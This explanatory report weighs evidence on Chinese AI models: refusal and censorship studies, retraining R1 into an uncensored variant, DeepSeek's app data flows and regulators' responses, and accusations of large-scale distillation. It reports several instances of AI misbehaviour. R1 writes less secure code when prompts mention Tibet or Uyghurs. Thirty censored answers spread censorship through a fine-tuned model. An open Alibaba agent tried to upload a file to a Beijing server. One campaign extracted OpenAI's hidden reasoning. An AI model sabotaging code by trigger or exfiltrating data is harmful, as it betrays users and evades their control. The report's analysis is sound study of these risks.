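Liu and colleagues tested newer Chinese models (ByteDance's Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) alongside four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In English, the Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels.

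The American models also refused 23 percent of requests concerning China and none concerning a foreign democracy, perhaps because organising a petition is riskier in China. A gap between China and elsewhere therefore isn't enough to prove Chinese censorship, but the Chinese models' gap was 62 points, nearly three times as large.

The Chinese models also refused more requests for help with organising people (60 percent) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33 percent). They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people even when the aim was to support the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned about collective action than criticism. But the models refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, which is more than that research would predict.

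A broader comparison in the same study was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models were especially likely to refuse harmful political requests, such as help with election manipulation, compared with other harmful requests. The Chinese models' refusal rate, relative to the American models', was 18 points higher for the political requests. However, about 17 of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four give a gap at least that large. The gap also disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, which shows that comparisons of average refusal rates can depend heavily on which American models a tester picks.

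Language also affects the result, and not always in the expected direction. Pan and Xu found that all models refused more often in Chinese than in English, although a model's country of origin mattered much more. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Chinese models' 62-point gap shrank to about 20 points when the researchers asked in Chinese. One reason is that 23 percent of the models' political answers in Chinese evaded the request without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those evasions as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but did not remove it.

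American models also refuse questions and give slanted answers. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* found that Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and that safety filters made Google's Gemini app refuse far more than other models. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compared DeepSeek's behaviour with that of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The evidence for Chinese censorship is the large difference between Chinese and American models on Chinese subjects, so it doesn't depend on the American models being neutral.

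### Deliberate training or one-sided text?

Any lab's model could repeat official views simply because it learned from text that censors had already cleaned. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a program that could tell sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91 percent accuracy, and found signs of censorship in every model it tested. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Nature* that used the open dataset CulturaX to examine how Chinese state media enter training data. The effects may extend to American models, but the study did not show that Beijing had deliberately manipulated them.

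One-sided pretraining text probably explains some of the slant in Chinese models, but not R1's behaviour. R1 and the released V3 share a base model, so they also share its pretraining text. If that text were responsible, V3 should censor about as much as R1. Yet when Naseh and colleagues gave V3 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, it censored only 13.4 percent of them. The difference must have arisen mainly in post-training, unless the Microsoft service on which the researchers ran V3 affected its answers.

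The comparison is somewhat biased against R1, because the researchers had kept only questions that it censored, but this selection explains very little of the difference. The researchers also wrote 2,880 new questions, 30 for each of 96 sensitive subjects, without selecting them in this way. R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects and more than 90 percent of the questions on another 20. Its lowest rate was 67 percent, on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign that led to a famine.

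Naseh and colleagues also tested R1 on sensitive text without asking it direct questions. They asked it to summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship. This doesn't rule out gaps in R1's knowledge, since a model with such gaps could still summarise a text, but it shows that R1 wasn't simply reacting to forbidden names.

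Liu and colleagues tested whether the newer models refused criticism because they mistook it for an attempt to organise people. They asked the models only to classify the requests. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95 percent of the mere criticism as not organising anyone, though they often refused such requests.

Together, these findings are good evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 to avoid some answers and recite others, but they don't show who made those choices. If Anthropic is right that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe answers, that would be more direct evidence of intent.

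Models trained on R1's outputs don't automatically inherit its censorship. The six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored at most 0.3 percent of the 10,030 questions. But a few censored examples can be enough to pass it on. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a training set of 1,000 examples, the model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. The 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its smaller models must have contained very few censored answers, or the much larger amount of ordinary material diluted them.

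### Removing censorship from R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, used R1's open weights to make an uncensored version called R1 1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers.

But an uncensored answer isn't necessarily correct. The researchers took 600 of the questions and compared R1 1776's answers with uncensored answers from the original R1. They used two OpenAI models to judge which answer was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58 percent of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5 percent. With 600 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so both results are clearly above an even split.

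In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both statements false, while the original R1 gave a more accurate account of his life. R1 therefore already had much of the knowledge, and Perplexity's retraining seems to have made the model more likely to answer but somewhat less accurate.

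The study also had GPT-4.1 judge which set of answers was closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and it chose the original R1's in 70 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence about bias because it treats one OpenAI model as a neutral standard and uses another as the judge. Still, the experiment shows that a company can remove refusals from an open-weight model without losing all the facts needed to answer. Users of a closed model such as Qwen4-Max can't modify it this way.

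### The 2026 models

Quelle and colleagues' July 2026 test compares newer models on the same claims. All requests were in English and went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many companies' models. The table gives the share of cases in which a model wrote a post that kept or strengthened the claim.

| Model | Neutral claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 percent | 18 percent |
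| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 percent | 41 percent |
| Kimi K3 | 88 percent | 24 percent |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 percent | 92 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 percent | 77 percent |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 percent | 90 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 percent | 83 percent |

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models were far less willing to criticise China, even though the claims were factual. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 behaved much like Gemini. Chinese rules evidently don't lead every lab to build the same restrictions into its English answers, at least not in every version that foreigners can use. GLM might be stricter in Chinese or in Zhipu's own app, which this test did not cover.

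The neutral and critical claims are imperfectly matched, since a post about the Olympics is less controversial than one about mass detention in Xinjiang. GPT-5.6 Sol's 18-point drop roughly indicates how much ordinary caution might contribute. Subtracting that would still leave V4 Flash with a drop of about 60 points.

It is unclear whether Chinese models have become more or less censored since 2025, because none of these studies put the same questions to both R1 and V4, or to both QwQ-32B and Qwen3.8 Max. R1's near-total censorship of direct questions and V4 Flash's 18 percent compliance come from different tasks. V4 Flash and V4 Pro also differ by 23 points, so one model's result can't be assumed to hold for another, even one from the same lab and generation. A researcher could settle the question for the open models by testing the old and new weights on the same questions.

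### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's main experiment tested whether political words made R1 write worse code, which is less obvious than a refusal. The researchers prepared 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to the model's instructions, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, including one with none, producing 30,250 answers per model. An AI judge scored the code for security flaws.

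When CrowdStrike's prompts had no added details, 19 percent of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase is 8 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms. CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs.

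Each combination produced 250 answers, so 27.2 percent is 68 answers. If the answers are independent, the confidence interval is 22 to 33 percent, which is above the baseline. But among 120 combinations, about three would rise that clearly above the baseline by luck, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it corrected for this. Luck is less likely to have raised the rates for Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong together, since these are the subjects one would have predicted.

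The judge may have made mistakes too. It agreed with a human reviewer on 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers, so its error rate was about as large as the effect for Tibet. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real difference, but the judge could have created a false one if it graded code more harshly when the code mentioned a controversial group. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the judge was given the added words.

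In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 repeatedly produced working sites with severe flaws, and one site left its administration page open to anyone. The website R1 made for a football fan club had less serious flaws. This supports the main finding, but the two requests differed in more than one word.

If the effect is real, it could be an unintended side effect of training. CrowdStrike suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 might have learned to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with something negative, and this could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. A modest rise in accidental flaws would also be a poor method of sabotage, because an attacker couldn't rely on finding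 one in any particular program.

One of CrowdStrike's results complicates that explanation. A smaller model, which DeepSeek based on Meta's Llama and trained on R1's outputs, often showed the effect even more strongly. Naseh and colleagues found that this model censored only 0.15 percent of their political questions. If political training caused the insecure code, the smaller model must have picked up that side effect with almost none of the censorship.

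Another possibility is that such words disrupt many models, whatever their political leanings. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but does not report how adding the political words changed their code. It also tested the phrase "run by the Islamic State" but did not report the result for R1. If that phrase also made R1's code worse, the cause would more likely be a general reaction to groups that the training text describes negatively than loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party.

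## Inspecting the app, its servers and its data flows

DeepSeek's app and website collect users' questions and files, along with details about their devices. Published weights can't show what the company does with this data. To find out where it goes, security researchers examine DeepSeek's internet-facing servers, or install the app on their own phones and record what it sends. Regulators can also demand answers from the company.

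A survey of servers can uncover a security hole but rarely shows who has already used it. Recording a phone's traffic shows what data leaves the phone and which address it goes to, but not what the company does with it. A regulator can ask the company, but may have to trust the answer, and a company with no office in the country may refuse to give one. The law generally lets researchers study their own phones and accounts, but most countries treat breaking into someone else's server as a crime, even if the intruder only wants to expose poor security.

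### The open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz took minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. They listed DeepSeek's subdomains, the separate addresses under its main web address, and found about 30. Most led to harmless pages such as the chatbot and its documentation. The researchers then checked for open ports, the numbered channels through which a server offers its services. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but two of DeepSeek's addresses also had ports 8123 and 9000 open. These led to the database, which ran on ClickHouse, a program for storing and searching large collections of logs.

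The database had a web page where any visitor could type commands. Wiz listed its tables and found one with more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, secret keys that programs use to identify themselves, and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to read passwords and files on the server.

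Wiz did not test whether that was possible. It wrote that it had run no intrusive queries "beyond enumeration", which means listing what was there. It must have looked at some entries, since it knew they contained chats, but it did not report copying the table or trying the keys. Wiz told DeepSeek immediately, and DeepSeek "promptly" closed the hole, though Wiz did not say how long this took. Wiz published its account on 29 January, two days before Fortune (2025) covered it.

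Nobody can repeat the check now that the database is closed. Wiz also had a commercial reason to publicise it, and its post ends with an offer to demonstrate its product. But Wiz named the servers, the ports and the table, and inventing those details would have been risky because DeepSeek could check them against its own records.

The date of the oldest entry doesn't show how long the database was open. DeepSeek may have been collecting logs privately before someone exposed them by mistake, or the database may have been open earlier and its older entries deleted. The number of users affected is also unclear. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) put it at "over one million users", apparently by confusing users with log lines. One conversation can produce many lines, and some lines may not relate to any user.

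No one outside DeepSeek knows whether somebody else copied the data. Wiz found the database within minutes using ordinary techniques, so a criminal or an intelligence service could have found it just as easily. DeepSeek's access records might answer the question, if it kept them.

### What the phone app sends

NowSecure (2025), an American company that sells security testing for mobile apps, published a study of DeepSeek's iPhone app on 6 February 2025. Its researchers ran the app on real iPhones and recorded its network traffic. They found that DeepSeek had switched off App Transport Security, an Apple safeguard that stops apps from sending data unencrypted. Switching it off doesn't mean that everything travels unencrypted, and NowSecure's list of network addresses shows a mixture:

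| Where the app sent data | What it sent | Encrypted connection? |
|---|---|---|
| A service that registers and profiles devices | Language setting, operating system and other device details | No, though the app separately encrypted some of the contents |
| Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business | Performance and tracking data | Yes |
| DeepSeek's chat servers | Logins, prompts and chat history | Yes |

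Someone who controlled a Wi-Fi network could have read or altered the registration data. NowSecure conceded that no single item was very risky but thought that the items, combined with data from other apps, could help identify a person.

NowSecure's study is evidence that the app exposed device details, not conversations, because the requests that carried chats used HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. BGR, a technology news site, reported instead that the app had sent users' chats over an unsecured connection. NowSecure's summary may have encouraged this reading, because it listed prompts among the data at risk.

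NowSecure also found weak encryption in the app. One component used Triple DES, an outdated method, with a key written into the program. Krebs on Security (2025) explained that anyone can extract such a key from the app. The component also left out the random starting value that normally makes the same text look different each time it is encrypted. NowSecure confirmed the flaw by intercepting the app's internal calls while it ran, and saw the key, the encrypted text and the decrypted result. In that test, the encrypted data was a user ID that the app had generated. The component's name begins with "BD", which may stand for ByteDance, so DeepSeek may have inherited the flaw from another company's software.

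The researchers also recovered a username and password from a file on the phone. An attacker would need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same, so this flaw is less serious for most people than an open database.

A server's address is poor evidence of where data ends up. NowSecure traced one of the Volcengine addresses to a machine in the United States, on an American telecommunications company's network. ByteDance could still have forwarded the data to China or read it from there. Other addresses in the traffic were in China.

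NowSecure tested one version of the DeepSeek app and published no equivalent results for ChatGPT or Claude. It called DeepSeek "high profile, but not unique", so its study is better evidence of particular flaws than of unusually bad security. A later update could have fixed those flaws or added new ones.

### The China Mobile code

Feroot Security, a Canadian company, examined DeepSeek's website instead of the phone app. It decoded a script on the login page that had been deliberately made hard to read, and found links to login systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company that American regulators had barred from operating in the United States. Tau (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*, that two academic security experts, Joel Reardon in Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, had independently confirmed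 the links.

The researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code was probably active for some users or some ways of logging in. It may check the phone numbers of China Mobile's own customers, though neither company answered the agency's questions. The researchers could have tested this by logging in from China with a China Mobile number and then with a foreign number, and comparing the traffic.

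Politicians soon made much stronger claims. Fortune (2025) quoted Congressman Darin LaHood, who was promoting a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, as saying that the program acquired American users' data "for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that in April the House Select Committee on China alleged that DeepSeek sent American users' information directly to the party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Feroot's finding doesn't support this allegation, because it showed only that the code existed and could contact China Mobile, not that the code had ever sent an American's data there, let alone that the party had received any.

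### South Korea's investigation

The best evidence of a particular data flow comes from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission. DeepSeek's service launched there on 15 January 2025. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that investigators soon detected the app contacting ByteDance's servers. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February, acknowledged that it had given Korean law too little attention, and gave the commission documents about its data transfers abroad.

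On 24 April, the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or telling them. One of the Chinese companies, Volcengine, had received the full text of users' prompts and information about their devices. DeepSeek admitted this but said it had used Volcengine's cloud services to improve security and the user experience. The commission replied that those purposes didn't require the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

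NowSecure had already seen the app contact Volcengine in February, but its list of addresses showed the prompts going to DeepSeek's own chat servers. If DeepSeek passed them on from there, a test on a phone could not have detected it. The commission could ask DeepSeek directly, and the company's admission is about the strongest evidence of the transfer that an outsider can get, but it does not show that ByteDance used the prompts for itself. DeepSeek told the commission that Volcengine was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations and would use the data only to run and improve the service.

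The number of people affected is much less certain. The commission estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred information from about 1.5 million users. Radio Free Asia reported this alongside a figure of about 50,000 daily users over one month, and 50,000 × 30 is 1.5 million. If the commission calculated it that way, it counted someone who used the app every day as 30 users. The true number could be from a little over 50,000 to 1.5 million, depending on how many people used the app on more than one day.

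During the investigation, DeepSeek also explained a widely quoted line in its privacy policy, which said that it collected users' "keystroke patterns or rhythms". These can help to identify a person by the way they type. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected this information in any country and had added the clause too early, while it was still designing the service. It then deleted the clause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The newspaper did not report whether the commission had verified the explanation. Even so, a privacy policy describes what a company allows itself to collect, so the clause is weak evidence that DeepSeek collected the data.

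DeepSeek had also used people's prompts to train its models without letting them refuse. It added an opt-out on 17 March, after the commission objected, and introduced age checks. The commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcengine and publish a Korean privacy policy. Such recommendations are binding only if the company accepts them. DeepSeek accepted some of them and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

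Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reported that the commission had inspected six other AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The commission's head of investigations said that services like ChatGPT also sent data abroad, but he objected that DeepSeek had not informed its users or obtained their permission.

### Italy and Berlin

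DeepSeek was less cooperative in Europe. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data the company collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, did not apply to it.

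The Garante found that the app was gone but that existing account holders could still use the service through the website. Its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) concluded that DeepSeek did serve people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. The order cited the company's inadequate answers, its incomplete English-only privacy policy, its storage of data in China and its lack of a representative in the EU.

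The Garante relied on DeepSeek's own policy for the claim that data was stored in China, and didn't trace any traffic. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* argues that the December 2024 policy left out where DeepSeek stored data, and that the company disclosed this only in an update on 14 February 2025. That seems wrong, because both the Garante and the Associated Press had cited the disclosure before the update.

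*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the Garante's ban on DeepSeek was still in force on 29 January 2026. DeepSeek did not name an EU representative until late May 2025. The Garante had also banned ChatGPT in March 2023, but it lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI appealed.

On 6 May 2025, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to stop sending personal data to China, meet the legal conditions for doing so, or withdraw its app from German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The two companies had to consider the report but did not have to remove the app.

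The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, records that both companies refused. At the end of 2025 the office was planning to file a complaint through the companies' internal procedure and could take the dispute to an outside settlement body if that failed. Germany had not banned the app, although some headlines about "illegal" content could give that impression.

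Some lawyers doubt that Berlin applied the right rules. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. A transfer usually means that a company in Europe sends the data to someone abroad, but DeepSeek had no European office and collected the data directly from users. Christakis and Raj therefore suggest that some regulators confused two parts of the law. Berlin's complaint also covered the Chinese contractors to which DeepSeek passed the data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* raises the concern that the approach makes Apple and Google decide complicated privacy disputes. These objections concern the law, not the facts, since DeepSeek itself says that the data goes to China.

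Many other actions against DeepSeek involved no finding about its data flows. Australia banned the app from government devices in February 2025 over security concerns, and the Czech government barred its public administration from using DeepSeek's services that July, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). A government can reasonably take such a precaution without proof of misuse. Ireland's regulator sent DeepSeek questions in January 2025, but a year later Christakis and Raj found no public information about the outcome. Counting each ban or inquiry as separate evidence would greatly exaggerate what regulators have established.

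### What Chinese law allows

DeepSeek has been open about storing data in China. The February 2025 version of its policy for European users stated that "our servers are located in the People's Republic of China". DeepSeek's current *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated on 10 February 2026, still lists Hangzhou DeepSeek, with a registered address in China, as the company responsible for users' data. According to the Berlin office, the stored data includes everything a user types, chat histories, uploaded files, and information about location, devices and networks. The policy's statement about where data is stored is credible because a company gains nothing by falsely telling foreign customers that it keeps their data in China.

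China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence work", in the translation quoted by the website Are We Screwed. The site concludes that DeepSeek cannot legally refuse a request from Chinese intelligence. Kamp was more careful, saying that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies and that users lack the enforceable rights and legal remedies they would have in the EU.

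These statements cover what the state may demand. None of the researchers or regulators discussed here documented Chinese authorities obtaining a DeepSeek user's chats. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an intelligence service would normally keep such a request secret, and neither a phone test nor a survey of servers would reveal it.

Under the GDPR, a company that sends data out of the EU must ensure that it stays protected to European standards, and DeepSeek failed to convince Berlin's data protection office that it did. A regulator can therefore rule against a company because of the access that Chinese law permits, without finding a case in which the authorities obtained data, whereas a journalist who reports that Beijing is reading people's conversations needs evidence that someone handed them over.

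### Running the model without DeepSeek

Users can avoid sending DeepSeek their data by running its published weights on their own computers. The weights can't contact a server by themselves, because a separate program loads them, runs the calculations and handles the output. If that program runs on a computer with no internet connection, the prompts stay there, so DeepSeek can't store them or train on them. NowSecure recommended this arrangement, or a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

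When Microsoft or another provider hosts a DeepSeek model, that provider receives the prompts instead of DeepSeek, so users have to check the provider's policy and the laws of the country where it keeps the data. Requests made through DeepSeek's own paid interface still go to DeepSeek.

Running the largest models privately is also expensive. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up about 552 gigabytes. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least seven of these chips. Smaller models distilled from R1 need much less hardware but are less capable.

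Self-hosting also doesn't change how the model behaves. A downloaded copy of R1 still censors its answers and keeps any tendency to write insecure code. The network risk can return if the user lets the model act as an agent, which runs commands and uses other software. Cohere reported that an open Alibaba model acting in this way tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing. A firewall that blocks unapproved outgoing connections would stop such an upload, whether it resulted from deliberate training or a mistake. It would not stop the model from putting a security flaw into a program that someone later connects to the internet.

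## Judging accusations of distillation

American AI companies and officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese labs of training models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini without permission. Neither side has all the records needed to settle the matter. The American companies can see who sent requests to their models, but only the Chinese labs know what they did with the answers.

### What an accuser has to show

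An accusation of distillation usually combines four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Who could show it, and how |
|---|---|
| Someone queried an American model on a large scale | The American company, from its logs |
| A particular Chinese lab was behind the requests | The American company or its government, from payments, network addresses or the identities of staff |
| The lab trained a particular model on the answers | The lab, from its training data; outsiders can look for traces in the model |
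| The answers account for much of the model's ability | The lab, by training one version with the answers and one without |

A company may know that somebody sent it millions of suspicious requests and still blame the wrong lab. Even if the company names the right lab, that lab may have sent the requests to compare Claude with its own model or to get help with its software. The lab may also have trained on the answers and gained little.

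Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab breaks Anthropic's rules just by using Claude, whatever it does with the answers. But most of the political argument is about whether Chinese labs owe their progress to American ones, and breaking the rules doesn't show that they do.

### The companies' accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar accusation that month.

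OpenAI was more specific in a February 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on China, which said that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, as Just Security reports. But nearly every developer who uses a paid interface writes code to access it, so DeepSeek's code matters only if it evaded OpenAI's restrictions or collected answers for training. Google also reported an attack that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

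Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three labs.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which isn't unusual for a busy customer. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their pattern, in which hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at one narrow skill. In DeepSeek's case, accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests. Unconnected customers would be unlikely to behave like this, so if Anthropic has described its logs accurately, someone was organising the queries to Claude.

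It is harder to work out who sent the requests. The labs reached Claude through companies that resell access, and one of these ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to separate the two but didn't explain how. Any error in separating them would change the number of requests attributed to each lab.

Anthropic nevertheless expressed "high confidence" in its attributions. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people using their systems. A link to a named researcher is much better evidence than a network address, which a reseller can disguise. But Anthropic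 published none of the underlying data, so the public has to trust its interpretation.

Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax comes closest to showing that a lab trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. A lab collecting training data would want answers from the newest model, but so would a lab comparing a competitor with its own product. The volume of traffic makes training the more likely purpose. Anthropic did not name the resulting model or report finding traces of Claude in it.

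DeepSeek used Claude differently, according to Anthropic, by having it grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can use such grades in reinforcement learning to decide which of its own model's attempts to reward. The model then learns from Claude's judgement without training on Claude's text, so a search for Claude's style might find nothing. Anthropic said DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to produce censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions. It inferred from the prompts that DeepSeek "likely" wanted the censorship-safe answers for training.

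In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, which it said ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* reports that the campaign used 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. The head of a security company told CyberScoop that with this volume "the goal was clearly replication". The volume suggests a serious purpose, but it doesn't show how well the copying worked.

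### Kimi K3 and the 15 days

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He named both the model that supplied the answers and the model trained on them, which went further than Anthropic had in February. But CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew.

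Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". Shen (2026) reported the reply and other objections to the accusation in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Xian's first date is misleading because Anthropic had already released Fable 5 before July. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anyone who collected Fable's answers before the withdrawal had them at least 33 days before K3's launch.

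The reply also assumes that Moonshot would have had to train all of K3 on Fable's answers. A lab normally uses another model's answers in post-training, which can be short. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 80 hours on 512 chips. K3 is much larger, so the same work would take longer or need more chips, but a few weeks could be enough. The dates do rule out any large role for Fable in K3's pretraining, which probably took months, but Moonshot could have used older Claude models, since Anthropic had attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it by February.

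If Will DePue's estimates for K3 are roughly right, Moonshot also paid for a very large training run of its own, and whatever it took from Claude supplemented that run.

### The September advisory

The broadest accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which they call Z.AI) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness.

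Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the advisory's details about each company unusually specific. The US agencies listed which American models each lab had used and often what for. For example, they wrote that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train K3 and data from GPT-4o to train the older K2. The American companies hold the logs of requests to their models, so the agencies presumably got much of their information from those companies. Where the advisory repeats what Anthropic and OpenAI had already alleged, it may not be independent confirmation.

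Some of the detail about DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so nothing it collected after that could have gone into the original versions. The list also includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, or combined several models under those two names. Either way, the list is not evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1, which caused the January 2025 shock.

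Other entries describe activities that aren't obviously distillation, or aren't forbidden. The agencies wrote that MiniMax's staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for internal software development. Many companies use it this way, although Anthropic doesn't allow Chinese companies to. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. Moonshot could run that model on its own machines without an account, and OpenAI would have no record of it.

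The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek did leave out the cost of data, but this probably lowered the figure only slightly. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would have cost $60,000, and several billion would still have cost well under a tenth of the $5.6 million. o1's answers could have been worth far more to DeepSeek than their price, because they might have saved it months of research, but no one has estimated how much.

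The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. NSA, CISA and FBI justified this by the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, inferring how much the labs gained from how much they took. The White House had made a more modest claim in April, when Kratsios wrote in a memo that foreign actors could not replicate the full capabilities of American models this way, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

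### OpenAI's July logs

On 30 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI normally shows users only the final answer, partly because other labs could learn from the reasoning. The people behind the campaign found a way to make the models reveal it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says they did not break into the company's databases or defeat its encryption.

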